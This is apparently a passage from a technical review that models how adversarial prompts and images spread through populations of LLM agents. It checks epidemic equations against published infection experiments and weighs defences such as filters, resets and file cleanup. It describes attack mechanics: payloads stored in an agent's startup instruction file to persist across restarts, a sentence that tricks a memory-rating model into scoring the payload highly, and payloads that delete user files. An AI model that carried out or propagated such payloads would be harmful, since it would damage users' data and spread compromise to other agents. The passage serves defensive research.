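The population size of 40,000 is already out of date, but this matters least. *ASTELD* (2026) cites reports of more than 500,000 internet-facing OpenClaw instances. Under the same assumptions, a population 12.5 times larger delays saturation by only about 1.6 cycles for Minimax and 2.4 for Kimi, and the endemic share doesn't change. However, the assumption that agents mix evenly is harder to believe for half a million agents than for 40,000.

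## Checking predicted curves against simulated outbreaks

Zhang and colleagues projected their AgentWorm curves without running a population of agents to check them against. Other researchers have run such populations. One set of runs matches the pairwise chat model to within a fraction of a percentage point, but only for a payload that almost never fails. Another set is closer to real office work but too small to test a curve.

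Papers on this topic use "simulation" in two senses. A random simulation applies the epidemic model's rules using random numbers, without running any language models. It marks each agent as a carrier or as susceptible, pairs the agents off in each round, and infects a susceptible answerer whenever a random number falls below $\beta$. In an agent simulation, every agent is a running language model, and the payload spreads only if that model picks it up and passes it on.

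A random simulation can expose algebra errors, for instance in the step that replaces a random number of new infections with its average. It can't show that $\beta$ is wrong or drifts from round to round, because the programmer chose its value.

### When theory fits simulation

Gu and colleagues write that their theory fits their simulations. The figure they cite compares the theoretical curves with random simulations of 16,384 agents, so it tests the equations against the rules they were derived from.

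The check is also easy to pass. The simulations start with half of the agents as carriers, except in runs that vary the starting share. From that start, the differential equation and the round-by-round recurrence never differ by more than about one percentage point at the default rates, and with 16,384 agents, chance moves the settled level by only about a third of a point. The differential equation's large timing error appears when an outbreak starts from very few carriers.

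*Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026) offers a useful compromise between the two kinds of simulation. The researchers collected 462 decisions from a DeepSeek model about whether to stay at home during an epidemic, fitted a response curve to them, and put that curve into a compartmental model (the family that includes SIS and SIR). The model reproduced the main patterns of an earlier agent simulation, such as a single wave at a high reproduction number and several waves at a low one. Its error against a random simulation shrank as the population grew, but that comparison again tests only the mathematics. The equivalent for adversarial prompts would be to measure agents' responses to a few hundred exposures, then use the equations to predict the spread.

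### The LLaVA runs

The agent simulations by Gu and colleagues date from 2024 and use LLaVA-1.5, an open model with 7 billion parameters that reads images and text. They are now outdated, and their infection rates are weak evidence about current models, but they are still the largest agent simulations of a spreading payload discussed here.

The standard run has 256 agents, each with a role description, a history of three exchanges and an album of ten images. One agent starts with the adversarial image. In the "low diversity" version the agents give short replies, and in the "high diversity" version they stay in character and write at length, which makes the attack harder. The researchers ran each setting with five harmful outputs as the target and averaged the results. They also tried four versions of the image, which differ in how much of it the attacker may alter.

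They report the share of agents that produce the exact harmful output in a given round. For a perfect image every carrier retrieves it and every retrieval works, so this share should track the share of carriers. A perfect image also means $\beta = 1$, and over so few rounds $\gamma$ should be close to 0. The pairwise recurrence then becomes

$$c_{t+1} = 1.5\,c_t - 0.5\,c_t^2$$

Here is what it predicts from one carrier among 256, next to the measured averages:

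| | Round 8 | Round 16 | Round 24 | First round at 90% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Recurrence, $\beta=1$, $\gamma=0$ | 9% | 83% | 99.9% | 17 |
| High diversity, four image types | 10–12% | 81–87% | 98–99% | 17–19 |
| Low diversity, four image types | 14% | 90–91% | 99% | 16 |

The high-diversity runs follow the prediction closely. The low-diversity runs are ahead of it, even though $\beta = 1$ and $\gamma = 0$ give the fastest average growth that the chat rules allow.

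The likely explanation is that Gu and colleagues reused one lucky sequence of random pairings across runs. In the low-diversity runs, the share of agents that had produced the harmful output at least once is identical for all four image types: 23.05% by round 8, 93.75% by round 16 and 99.61% by round 24. These shares correspond to 59, 240 and 255 of the 256 agents. Averages over five targets would be unlikely to match whole numbers of agents every time unless the pairings were the same in every run and almost no transmission failed. If so, that sequence happened to put the first carriers in the questioner's role a little more often than average.

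The reported standard deviations are calculated over the five harmful outputs, so they leave out variation from the random pairings. At $\beta = 1$ and $\gamma = 0$, chance in the early pairings shifts the whole curve by about one and a half rounds in either direction. A lead of one round is therefore unremarkable, but 20 runs with the same pairings give about as much information about timing as one run.

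A shorter album is a harder test because it changes the recovery rate. In an album of two images, the adversarial one drops out once two newer images have arrived. An agent receives an image every other round on average, so this takes about four rounds and $\gamma$ is about 0.25. With $\beta = 1$, the model predicts that the infected share of agents settles at $1 - 2 \times 0.25 = 50\%$. In the simulations, the share of agents behaving harmfully passed 90% by round 23 or 24 for all four image types.

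The constant-rate model fails here because most of the newer images late in an outbreak are also adversarial, so a carrier that loses one copy has usually received another. If carriers always send the image, an agent is clean only when the last two images it received both came from clean agents. In a steady state, the fraction of carriers $c$ must then satisfy $c = 1-(1-c)^2$, which is true only for $c = 0$ and $c = 1$. An outbreak that takes hold should end near 100%, as these did. Growth was slower than with ten images, where the same attacks took 17 to 18 rounds to reach 90%. That slowdown was in line with the model, but the predicted endemic level was badly wrong.

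Ordinary text injections and images with written instructions infected no agents in the same population. The experiments therefore mostly cover payloads that nearly always work or never work, and the threshold at $\beta = 2\gamma$ lies between these extremes.

### A million agents in 31 rounds

The best-known claim in the paper by Gu and colleagues is that if one of one million agents receives the adversarial image, about 100% of them are infected after 27 to 31 rounds. The claim appears in the caption of the paper's opening figure.

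The recurrence doesn't allow this from a single carrier. Even with $\beta = 1$ and $\gamma = 0$, the number of carriers grows by a factor of at most 1.5 per round on average. With one initial carrier among 1,048,576 agents (the actual size of the run), 5% of agents are carriers after 27 rounds and 23% after 31. The share reaches 43% in round 33, passes half in round 34, and takes about 41 rounds to reach 99%. Chance early in the outbreak could shorten this by a few rounds, but not by fourteen.

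(The differential equation is more forgiving. It puts the halfway point at round 28 and reaches 84% by round 31, so anyone who checks the caption against the paper's closed formula might let it pass.)

The gap arises because the run began with 1,024 carriers, one in every 1,024 agents. Growing from one carrier to 1,024 would have taken about $\ln 1024/\ln 1.5 = 17$ more rounds, so a run that began with one carrier would have needed roughly 44 to 48 rounds to reach the same point. Even with the larger starting number, simulating 32 rounds with a million agents would take eight A100 graphics processors nearly a month.

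With the right starting share, the agreement is excellent. The recurrence passes half between rounds 16 and 17 and reaches 99.9% at round 27. Gu and colleagues also ran smaller populations with the same starting share, and they give the result of each at round 22:

| Agents | Carriers at the start | Harmful output at round 22 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 16,384 | 16 | 95.03% |
| 131,072 | 128 | 96.02% |
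| 1,048,576 | 1,024 | 96.23% |
| Recurrence | 1 in 1,024 | 96.25% |
| Differential equation | 1 in 1,024 | 98.3% |

The three runs match the recurrence but not the differential equation. The smallest run falls short by about as much as chance would produce, because starting with 16 carriers makes the timing uncertain by about a third of a round. That is enough to move the figure at round 22 by about a point.

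The epidemic model deserves some credit for this. Although the agents were language models with different roles and chat histories, random pairing and a nearly perfect image were enough to predict their collective behaviour almost exactly. But each population size had only one run with one harmful output, and the prediction assumed $\beta = 1$ and $\gamma = 0$, so it used no measured rates that could have been wrong. The results were different in the runs with a short album, where recovery mattered.

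### Thirty assistants and a shared folder

The outbreaks in *Share-Borne AI Virus* are closer to how people use assistants now. Besides the small groups described earlier, the researchers built three larger settings with 30 people and their assistants, and ran each of the four models once in each setting, for 12 runs in total. At the start of a run, three assistants chosen at random but far apart in the sharing network held a file containing the payload. Each run had about 190 scheduled tasks and ended after 51 to 55 time steps, when every assistant was infected or the payload could no longer reach the rest.

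By the end, the payload had infected at least 90% of assistants in every run with GPT-OSS-120B or DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The final share was 77–97% in Kimi-K2.6 runs and 60–80% in GPT-5.6 Luna runs. These figures count goal infections, but counting only full infections changes no run by more than two assistants. Infections rose almost linearly, by about one assistant every two steps, and somewhat more slowly for Luna. By step 20, 28% of Luna assistants and 36–43% of assistants running the other models were infected.

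The researchers expect linear growth if spread is limited by how often people exchange files, but that limit alone doesn't make growth linear. In an SIS model, rare contacts slow the outbreak, but early growth is still exponential because new infections are proportional to the number of carriers.

However, a straight line is weak evidence against the SIS model, because these populations leave almost no room for an exponential phase. Three carriers only have to double a little more than three times to fill a group of 30. Suppose the infected share follows a logistic curve, starting at three assistants and growing by 9% a step while carriers are rare. Compare it with a line that adds one assistant every two steps:

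| Step | 0 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Logistic curve | 3 | 6.4 | 12.1 | 18.7 | 24.1 | 27.3 |
| Straight line | 3 | 8 | 13 | 18 | 23 | 28 |

The logistic curve and the straight line never differ by as many as two assistants. The published curves are also averages over three settings, and averaging S-shaped curves that start rising steeply at different times produces a curve flatter than any of them. A simulation that started with one carrier among 1,000 assistants would show which one is right. At the same rates, the logistic curve would reach 500 assistants after about 77 steps, when the line would have reached 39.

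### Reproduction numbers from transmission trees

The logs of these runs record which assistant read which file, so the researchers could estimate who infected whom. They attributed each infection to the last file from the attacker or an infected assistant that the assistant had read before it was infected. The judge had examined the file in 24 of these links and found it infected in 23.

From the resulting trees they calculated $R$ and the generation interval, which is the time between an assistant's own infection and the infections it causes:

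| Model | $R$, infected by step 15 | Number of assistants | $R$, infected in steps 16–30 | Median generation interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 1.32 | 19 | 0.94 | 9 steps |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 2.12 | 25 | 0.41 | 10 steps |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 1.57 | 30 | 0.57 | 10 steps |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.59 | 29 | 0.68 | 10 steps |
| All four | 1.66 | 103 | not given | 10 steps |

(The text of the paper gives 10 steps for every model, while its table has 9 for Luna.)

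*Share-Borne AI Virus* describes every model as above the epidemic threshold at the start, but the data don't establish this for Luna. Luna's 19 assistants averaged 1.32 infections each. If infections per assistant follow a Poisson distribution, which fits the Luna runs, the 95% interval is about 0.8 to 1.8, which includes values below the threshold of 1. Kimi's average of 2.12 depends heavily on one assistant that infected 19 others. Without that assistant the average is about 1.4, so the ranking of the models by early $R$ is unreliable.

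The later fall below 1 is real but nearly unavoidable. The 12 runs produced 318 infected assistants, 32 of which were given the attacker's files at the start. Each of the other 286 had a single source, so the average number of infections caused per carrier can't be much above $286/318 = 0.9$, however potent the payload is. The 103 early carriers caused about 171 infections, so the other 215 caused at most 115 or so, or about 0.5 each. Any payload that infects most of a small closed group will show the same fall. The researchers also note that assistants infected near the end had little time to infect others, so they report no $R$ beyond step 30.

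The early values aren't $R_0$ either, because about a third of the assistants were already infected by step 20, when many of the early carriers had not yet passed the payload on. $R_0$ must therefore be higher than 1.66. It is also hard to define here, because infected assistants never lost the payload and could keep spreading it until the run ended.

The generation interval depends mostly on the schedule. Half of all intervals lay between 7 and 16 steps, which the researchers attribute to how often each assistant gets a turn. An assistant that acted ten times as often would presumably have a much shorter interval with the same model and payload.

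$R$ and the generation interval together imply a growth rate, which can be roughly checked against the runs. An outbreak that multiplies by 1.66 every 10 steps doubles in $10 \times \ln 2/\ln 1.66 = 14$ steps, so three carriers would become about eight by step 20. With every model except Luna, the runs had 11 to 13 infected assistants by then, so the outbreaks grew faster than this estimate. This is probably partly because quick transmissions affect growth more than the median one does, since the assistants they infect start infecting others sooner. The depletion that lowers $R$ also contributes.

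### What a curve can identify

So far this section has used rates to predict curves. Modellers often want to do the reverse and estimate $\beta$ and $\gamma$ from an observed outbreak, but this works less well than it seems to.

In the pairwise model, carriers multiply by $1 + g$ per round while they are rare, with $g = \beta/2 - \gamma$. Early data can therefore determine $g$ and nothing else. A payload with $\beta = 0.8$ and $\gamma = 0.1$ has $g = 0.3$, and so does one with $\beta = 0.6$ and $\gamma = 0$. These are the carrier shares for both under the recurrence, starting from one agent in 1,000:

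| Round | $\beta=0.8$, $\gamma=0.1$ | $\beta=0.6$, $\gamma=0$ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| 15 | 4.9% | 4.9% |
| 20 | 16% | 17% |
| 25 | 40% | 45% |
| 30 | 64% | 79% |
| 40 | 75% | 99% |

Up to round 20, the curve that settles at 75% and the one that settles at 100% differ by less than one percentage point, far less than the variation caused by chance in the first few pairings. A forecaster at round 20 therefore cannot tell from the curve at which level the outbreak will settle.

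Waiting for the plateau helps if the data count carriers. The plateau gives $\gamma/\beta$, the early growth gives $\beta/2-\gamma$, and two equations determine two unknowns (as long as the number of contacts is known and the rates stay constant). But researchers often see only harmful behaviour. If a carrier shows symptoms with probability $\alpha$, the visible share is $p = \alpha c$, and substituting this into the recurrence gives

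$$p_{t+1} = (1+g)\,p_t - \frac{\beta}{2\alpha}\,p_t^2$$

Now only $g$ and the ratio $\beta/\alpha$ affect the curve. If the first payload has $\alpha = 0.95$ and starts with three carriers, and the second has $\alpha = 0.7125$ and starts with four, then both have $\beta/\alpha = 0.842$ and start with 2.85 visibly infected agents on average. Their expected visible curves are identical in every round and settle at 71%.

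The difference matters when someone tries to stop the outbreak, because two outbreaks that have looked the same throughout can respond to the same defence in opposite ways. In the first case, a filter that blocks 80% of transmissions lowers $\beta$ from 0.8 to 0.16, which is below $2\gamma = 0.2$, so the outbreak dies out. In the second case, the filter lowers $\beta$ to 0.12, but carriers never recover, so their number keeps growing by 6% a round.

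The choice of equations adds another layer. *How Affect Propagates among LLM Agents* fitted both standard models to alarm in a simulated evacuation, where the alarmed share of the crowd rose from 5% to 47% within 20 seconds and later levelled off at about 22%. SIS fits to the separate runs gave a median $R_0$ of 1.4. The SIR fit to the average curve gave 5.0. An SIR outbreak has to end, so the only way to imitate a plateau was to push the recovery rate down to 0.02, and that inflated the ratio. The paper rightly calls the 5.0 uninterpretable. (The crowd also reached a safe area partway through, which probably changed the true rates.)

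Deliberately interrupting contact between agents avoids much of this problem. Stopping all contacts once the outbreak has settled measures $\gamma$ as the isolation experiment does, but on the whole population, and the rest of the curve then gives $\beta$. An agent simulation can do this with a few lines of code, though the number of infected agents may hardly decline in the time available if the payload survives in their files.

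### A test procedure

None of the published outbreaks discussed here tests an epidemic model in the strict sense, with rates measured beforehand and a forecast made before the run. It would not be difficult to do. A reasonable procedure looks like this:

1. Measure $\beta$, $\gamma$ and, if only behaviour is visible, $\alpha$ on agents outside the outbreak, using the model's own definition of a contact. Gu and colleagues calculated $\beta$ and $\alpha$ round by round from the outbreaks themselves. That helped them diagnose failed attacks, but rates taken from a run can't count as a prediction of that run.

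2. Turn the measurements into a range of curves. Draw $\beta$ and $\gamma$ from their confidence intervals, run a random simulation with the real number of agents and initial carriers, and repeat a thousand times or so. *EpidemIQs* (2025), which describes language-model agents that carry out epidemic modelling, has a routine along these lines. It runs each scenario 75 times, takes the mean and median curves, and estimates the doubling time from a straight line through the logarithm of the early counts. Its outbreak probability needs changing, though. It counts runs with a final size above zero, and since every run starts with 1% infected, practically all of them would qualify. Counting runs that infect at least ten times the starting number would be more informative.

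3. Write the forecast down, then run agents with roles, tasks and pairings that played no part in the measurements. After that, change something the model claims to handle, such as the population size or the contacts per round, and forecast again without refitting. The short album is an example of a change that exposed a wrong assumption. The 36 small groups in *Share-Borne AI Virus* could have supplied the rates for a forecast of the 30-assistant runs, but the researchers compared only how many hops the chains reached.

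4. Compare the forecast with a plain logistic curve fitted to the first third of the run. The solution of the pairwise equation is itself a logistic curve, so a good fit after the event is no evidence for the measured rates. The epidemic model should win late in the run, because early data can't fix the logistic curve's ceiling and separately measured rates can. If it doesn't win, the measurements have added nothing to the forecast.

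5. Switch off parts of the simulator one at a time. Liu (2026), in *The Contagion Tensor*, studied how far agents' outputs drift when they communicate, as a ratio to the drift of an isolated agent. In a simulation the ratio was 1.40 with images and 0.84 with text. The whole difference came from one hand-written module that disturbed the output whenever the input was an image, and without it the image figure fell to 0.87. (Real images later gave 1.72 with GPT-4o-mini, so the module may have pointed in the right direction, but the simulation was no evidence for that.) For an outbreak, the obvious control is a run with a harmless message in place of the payload, which should produce no carriers at all.

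6. Repeat the runs with different pairings and publish every curve, because an average can describe a run that never happened. In the evacuation study the alarmed share levelled off at 22% on average over 20 runs, but the individual runs ended anywhere between 0% and 76%. Few repetitions are also risky. Liu found a ratio of 3.3 from five repetitions with real models, and it shrank to about 1 with more repetitions and better controls. For 256 agents and a perfect image, the recurrence and the differential equation place the halfway point about two rounds apart. Five runs with fresh pairings would give the average timing to within about 1.4 rounds, which is only just enough to tell them apart.

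## Allowing for memory and shared files

In an SIS model, a carrier's chance of losing the payload is the same in every round, whatever it has received since it was infected. The runs with a two-image album showed that this assumption can be badly wrong, because a second copy of the image may arrive before the first drops out. Other kinds of memory can also prolong an infection, and a shared file can reintroduce a payload after every agent has lost it.

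### When newer images push out the payload

In *Agent Smith*, a carrier recovers when newer images push the adversarial one out of its album. With an album of $M$ images and one new image every other round, this takes $2M$ rounds on average. A simple approximation is to set the recovery rate $\gamma$ to $1/(2M)$ and treat it as constant.

Gu and colleagues tried albums of two to ten images with 256 agents. The measured columns below are averages over their four versions of the adversarial image:

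| Images in the album | Harmful output at round 16 | First round at 90% | Calculated early growth per round |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 52% | 23.3 | 31% |
| 4 | 77% | 18.6 | 46% |
| 6 | 89% | 16.9 | 49% |
| 8 | 88% | 17.3 | 50% |
| 10 | 86% | 17.5 | 50% |

The last column is a calculation, not a measurement. It gives the growth rate $g$ while carriers are rare, for a perfect image ($\beta = 1$), and comes from solving

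$$g = \frac{\beta}{2}\left[1 - \frac{1}{(1+2g)^{M}}\right]$$

by repeated substitution. Without the bracket, this is the growth of an outbreak in which nobody recovers. The bracket subtracts the infections that carriers no longer cause once the image has left their albums. In a fast outbreak that loss is small, because most carriers at any moment caught the image only a few rounds ago. This explains why going from two images to six speeds up the spread a lot and going from six to ten does not.

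The measured spread even slowed slightly once albums held more than six images. Gu and colleagues suggest that agents retrieve the adversarial image less reliably when the album holds more harmless ones. That is plausible, but most of the drop comes from one version of the image, whose spread fell from 88% to 78% at round 16 while the other three barely moved. If the explanation is right, a longer album lowers both rates in the model, $\gamma$ and $\beta$.

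They also varied the number of past exchanges that agents remember, from 3 to 15, and found no consistent effect. This is expected, since the payload is stored in the album and not in the text history.

### A memory of ten images, worked through

Nearly perfect images infect almost everyone at any of these album lengths, so the runs reveal little about where a weaker payload would settle. Take an album of ten images and $\beta = 0.2$. Ten newer images take 20 rounds to arrive, so constant recovery means $\gamma = 1/20$, and the pairwise model predicts an endemic level of

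$$c^* = 1 - \frac{2\gamma}{\beta} = 1 - \frac{0.1}{0.2} = 50\%$$

Now apply the album rule directly. An agent is a carrier if at least one of the last ten images it received was adversarial. Each of those images came from a carrier with probability $c$, and a carrier sends the adversarial image with probability $\beta$. The chance that all ten were harmless is therefore $(1-\beta c)^{10}$, and in a steady state

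$$c = 1 - (1 - \beta c)^{10}$$

A guess of $c = 0.8$ gives 0.825, and further substitutions converge to 0.842. So about 84% of agents are carriers, not 50%.

Both calculations give $R_0 = 2$, because a carrier asks about ten questions before the image drops out and infects a fifth of the agents it asks. Both also put the threshold at $\beta = 0.1$. They differ when one carrier sends the image to another. This has no effect in the SIS model, but in the album it adds a fresh copy, which lasts until ten more images have arrived. At the settled level, the average carrier holds two copies, and the chance of losing the payload is about 1.6% per round instead of 5%. An experiment that isolates carriers among clean agents would correctly measure a loss after about 20 rounds, but an SIS model using that measurement would overestimate the loss rate during an outbreak.

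(The fixed lifetime is not to blame. If every carrier lost the image exactly 20 rounds after first catching it, whatever it received in the meantime, the outbreak would settle at 50% as well.)

The gap between the two predictions is large at most values of $\beta$:

| $\beta$ | $R_0$ | Constant recovery | Any of the last ten images |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.11 | 1.1 | 9% | 19% |
| 0.15 | 1.5 | 33% | 63% |
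| 0.2 | 2 | 50% | 84% |
| 0.3 | 3 | 67% | 97% |
| 0.5 | 5 | 80% | 99.9% |

The right-hand column is close to the final sizes of an SIR outbreak with the same $R_0$ because, for a long album with $R_0$ held fixed, the equation becomes $c = 1 - e^{-R_0 c}$, the SIR final-size equation. Both quantities count the agents that the payload has reached at least once, during the whole outbreak in the SIR model and within the agent's memory in this one.

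Estimating $R_0$ from the plateau overestimates it here. Putting the 84% plateau into $R_0 = 1/(1-c)$ gives 6.3, which suggests that a filter must block 84% of transmissions to stop the outbreak. The true $R_0$ is 2, so blocking slightly more than half would be enough.

Early growth is also faster. No carrier loses the image until ten newer ones have arrived, so young outbreaks have hardly any recoveries. For $\beta = 0.2$, the growth formula gives 7.5% per round, compared with 5% under constant recovery.

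The 84% depends on these assumptions:

- Agents mix evenly and answer in half of all rounds, and images enter an album in no other way.
- A carrier sends the image with probability 0.2 however many copies it holds. If extra copies leave fewer harmless images to compete with, $\beta$ rises during the outbreak and the true level is higher.
- The ten images came from independent partners, and the carrier share did not change while they arrived.
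- Nobody cleans the albums.

### Payloads that have to compete for retrieval

With ten images in the album, $\beta = 0.2$ means that carriers choose the adversarial image twice as often as an average one. If they chose at random from an album of $M$ images, $\beta$ would be $1/M$. A carrier asks $M$ questions before it loses the image, so $R_0$ would be $M \times 1/M = 1$ at any album length. Under these chat rules, a payload can spread only if agents retrieve it more often than the average item in their memory.

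Lee and Tiwari (2024) came close to testing this in *Prompt Infection*, which simulated towns of 10 to 50 GPT-4o agents that talked in random pairs. One agent started out compromised. The agents stored what they heard as text and retrieved three memories at a time. Each memory's rank depended on its relevance to the conversation, how recently the agent had last retrieved it, and an importance score from 1 to 10 given by a language model.

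The payload initially received low importance ratings as a memory, averaging 1.94 from GPT-4o over 100 runs and 1.00 from GPT-3.5. After the researchers added a sentence asking any model that rates the text to give it the top score, the averages rose to 10.00 and 9.84, respectively.

With the added sentence, the payload infected every agent in all five town sizes. Without it, the number of infected agents fell to zero after about three turns. Lee and Tiwari attribute this to competition from memories with higher scores. Presumably an agent with only a few memories retrieves all of them, and stops retrieving the payload as soon as it has more than three.

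The agents, contacts and nearly all of the wording were the same in both cases, so a model with one $\beta$ and one $\gamma$ per language model could not have predicted the difference. Under the scoring system, recovery also depends on use, because each retrieval resets the recency score and makes the next one more likely. A payload that an agent keeps using is therefore hard to lose. By contrast, an image in an Agent Smith album drops out on schedule even if the agent has used it in every round.

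"Recovered" is also a doubtful label for the agents in runs where the infection died out. They stopped passing the payload on, but nothing in the description suggests that it left their memory. A later conversation on a related subject might make the payload relevant enough for them to retrieve it, which Lee and Tiwari did not test. They also tried only the highest and lowest importance scores, so the score at which the payload would start to spread is unknown.

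Full infection took 4.7 turns in a town of 10 agents and 10.7 in a town of 50, which is 47% and 21% as many turns as there were agents. They conclude from the lower percentage that the infection becomes more efficient in larger populations. The drop isn't evidence of faster spread, because the percentage falls whenever the time grows more slowly than the population, as it does in any outbreak that starts exponentially.

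### Which file holds the payload

Agents built since then often keep their memory in files that the software treats in different ways. The chain experiment in *Mind Viruses*, published in August 2026, shows how much this matters. The software wipes an agent's context after every session, so a payload can survive only in files. Each agent starts with a private workspace containing an empty memory file and SOUL.md, which holds its basic instructions. Whenever the agent starts up, the software puts SOUL.md into the system prompt. In a session, two agents can message each other, and either can ignore the other.

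The chain starts with one agent whose SOUL.md contains the payload. This agent meets $N$ fresh agents, each in a separate session. The agents that catch the payload then split the next $N$ sessions equally, again with fresh partners, and each later hop repeats this. Keeping $N$ fixed stops the number of sessions from growing from hop to hop, and the fraction of sessions that infect the partner estimates the infection probability at that hop. If that probability is $p$, the payload spreads when each carrier meets more than about $1/p$ agents.

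The researchers ran four payloads that make an agent do something specific, from leaving an advertisement in a text file to deleting the user's files. An agent counted as infected if it did so and also wrote the instructions for spreading into its files. The infection rate dipped at the second hop, mostly because the payload had merged with the default contents of SOUL.md, and then stayed roughly constant. The breakdown by storage place is more revealing:

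| Carrier | Share of later attempts | Infected the partner | Carrier never passed it on | Partner refused or failed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First agent in the chain | – | 61% | 1% | 38% |
| Payload in SOUL.md | 88% | 55% | 23% | 22% |
| Payload in another file | 12% | 17% | 68% | 14% |

Weighting the last two rows gives an infection rate of about 50% after the first hop, so a carrier needs to meet a little more than two agents to keep the payload spreading. The real uncertainty is larger than the published error bars, because the researchers calculated them separately for each hop, taking the previous hop's carriers as given, and all the sessions at one hop descend from the same few agents.

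A payload in SOUL.md infected three times as many partners as one in another file, mostly because agents often overlook or dismiss a payload in an ordinary file and so don't pass it on. When the carrier did pass it on, the success rates were much closer, at about 71% for SOUL.md and 55% for other files.

A modeller could represent this with two groups of carriers, giving those with the payload in SOUL.md an infection probability of 0.55 and those with it in an ordinary file 0.17. If an operator made SOUL.md read-only and every payload ended up in an ordinary file, a carrier would need about six contacts instead of two to sustain the outbreak. This is a rough guide, since the payloads in these tests mostly aimed for SOUL.md and an attacker could design one for ordinary files.

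Other content in the workspace competes with the payload here as well. An explicit warning almost stopped transmission, and other changes, such as giving the agents coding tasks, reduced it. Carriers that found half-finished project files when they were activated often continued the project and did not act on the payload.

The 68% in the table is not a recovery rate, because an agent that fails to mention the payload in one session still has it on disk and might mention it in the next. The experiment follows each carrier through only one session, so it can't show how long an agent stays infected. AgentWorm's payload sat in a configuration file that loads at every start, and it survived every restart in the test. This suggests that an agent with the payload in SOUL.md may stay infected until somebody edits the file.

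### Shared files as a reservoir

In the models so far, only agents carry the payload. When agents read each other's documents, the documents hold it too, and it stays there when the agents recover. Epidemiologists call such a store outside the hosts a reservoir, and contaminated water is the usual example. Modeling a reservoir requires a second equation to track the documents that hold the payload.

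Let $i$ be the share of agents that are carriers, as before, and let $F$ be the number of infected files in circulation per agent. A carrier produces infected files at a rate $a$, which is the number of files it writes per step times the chance that a file contains the payload. An infected file converts susceptible agents at a rate $b$, which is the number of agents that read it per step times the chance that a reader catches the payload. Agents recover at rate $\gamma$, and files go out of circulation at rate $\delta$. Then

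$$\frac{di}{dt} = b\,F\,(1-i) - \gamma\, i, \qquad \frac{dF}{dt} = a\, i - \delta F$$

A carrier lasts $1/\gamma$ steps and so leaves behind $a/\gamma$ infected files. Each file lasts $1/\delta$ steps and so infects $b/\delta$ agents if all its readers are susceptible. The number of agents that one carrier infects is the product:

$$R_0 = \frac{a}{\gamma}\cdot\frac{b}{\delta}$$

(Some papers on two-stage epidemics take the square root, which counts the step from agent to file as a generation of its own. The threshold is at 1 either way.)

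*Share-Borne AI Virus* supplies some of the numbers. Besides the conversion rates of 69–100%, it reports that infected assistants reproduced the goal in 69% of the files they wrote, and about half as often with GPT-5.6 Luna and Kimi-K2.6. For an example, suppose that each agent writes a file every ten steps, that 70% of a carrier's files are infected and that 80% of readers catch the payload. Then add three invented figures: a file stays in circulation for 40 steps, two agents read it in that time, and operators reset an agent every 20 steps on average. This gives $a = 0.07$, $b = 0.04$, $\gamma = 0.05$ and $\delta = 0.025$, and

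$$R_0 = \frac{0.07}{0.05}\times\frac{0.04}{0.025} = 1.4 \times 1.6 = 2.24$$

The endemic level is still $1 - 1/R_0$, or 55%. If carriers reproduce the goal half as often, $R_0$ falls to 1.12 and the endemic level to 11%.

The outbreak grows more slowly through shared files than through direct messages. The number of carriers initially grows by about 1.7% per step, compared with about 6% in a plain SIS model with the same $R_0$ and recovery rate, because an infected file passes the prompt on only when an agent later reads it.

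It is tempting to conclude from the formula that long-lived files are always worse. This is true only if the extra time brings extra readers. If people open a fixed number of files per day, old documents compete with new ones for their attention, so $b$ shrinks in proportion to $\delta$ and the file lifetime cancels out of $R_0$. The researchers behind *Mind Viruses* saw this kind of competition when they moved their chain to a local imitation of Moltbook, the social network for AI agents, where a payload had to travel in public posts. The search method that had produced infectious payloads for direct messages failed there. One reason was that unrelated posts diluted the payload, and another was that agents trusted posts less than messages. (A hybrid payload that spread only partly through posts did moderately well with Gemini 3 Flash.)

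### Why resetting the agents may not be enough

Suppose the example outbreak has settled, with 55% of agents infected and about 1.55 infected files per agent. An operator resets every agent at the same moment and leaves the files alone. The carriers are gone, but the next agents to open a shared document start catching the payload again. The table gives the share of carriers after that reset, and after the opposite measure, in which somebody deletes every infected file but doesn't touch the agents:

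| Steps afterwards | Every agent reset once | Every infected file deleted once |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0% | 55% |
| 5 | 24% | 44% |
| 10 | 36% | 36% |
| 20 | 46% | 29% |

Neither measure ends the outbreak on its own. After the reset, the outbreak regains most of its size within 20 steps. After the deletion, the share of carriers falls to about 28% and then climbs, because the remaining carriers write new infected files. Doing both at once ends the outbreak if they miss no carriers or infected files. If the operator instead keeps all the agents clean and waits for the files to go out of circulation, the number of infected files in a population of 1,000 agents would take about 290 steps to fall from 1,550 to below one.

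*Share-Borne AI Virus* argues that resetting an assistant's memory does not end an outbreak, because the next infected file can reinfect the assistant. The researchers did not test resets, so this is an inference, but in their runs with 30 assistants, some files did stay dangerous for a long time.

The clearest case is a document that an infected DeepSeek-V4-Pro assistant wrote at step 5. It directly infected 14 assistants over the next 41 steps. The paper credits it with 22 of the 30 infections in that run, and the eight of those 22 that were not direct presumably spread through the first 14 assistants. Resetting all the assistants at step 20 would have left the document in place, and more assistants would have read it afterwards.

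A planted file can also infect later readers after the first one resists it. In another DeepSeek run, the first assistant to read one of the planted files never took up the goal. In a model with agents only, that introduction would have failed. But three assistants that read the file later were all infected, and their chains account for 25 of the run's 28 infections. At Luna's conversion rate of 0.69, a file fails to infect anyone 31% of the time if it has one reader and less than 1% of the time if it has four independent readers.

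Files also allow an outbreak to pause. In one GPT-OSS-120B run, the chain descending from one planted file infected no assistants between step 11 and step 34, then infected five more. After 23 steps without an infection, an operator might well have declared the chain extinct. Suppose one infected file is left, all its readers are susceptible, and 23 steps pass without an infection. At the example rates, the file has about a 43% chance of still being in circulation and about a one in four chance of infecting another assistant later.

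These long tails come from a simulated schedule, so they are limited evidence about real offices. The researchers designed the workflow so that between two and six independent files could reach every assistant, to keep outbreaks from dying out too easily. In many workplaces, people read a document only in the week it appears, so $\delta$ is high and resetting the agents is more likely to work. The relevant measurement is the age of each file when an agent opens it, which many document systems already log. If most reads are of files less than a day old, agents that stay offline for a few days after a reset will avoid most of the reservoir. If a few templates or handbooks are read steadily for months, somebody has to find and clean those files first.

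## Allowing for changing payloads and unequal agents

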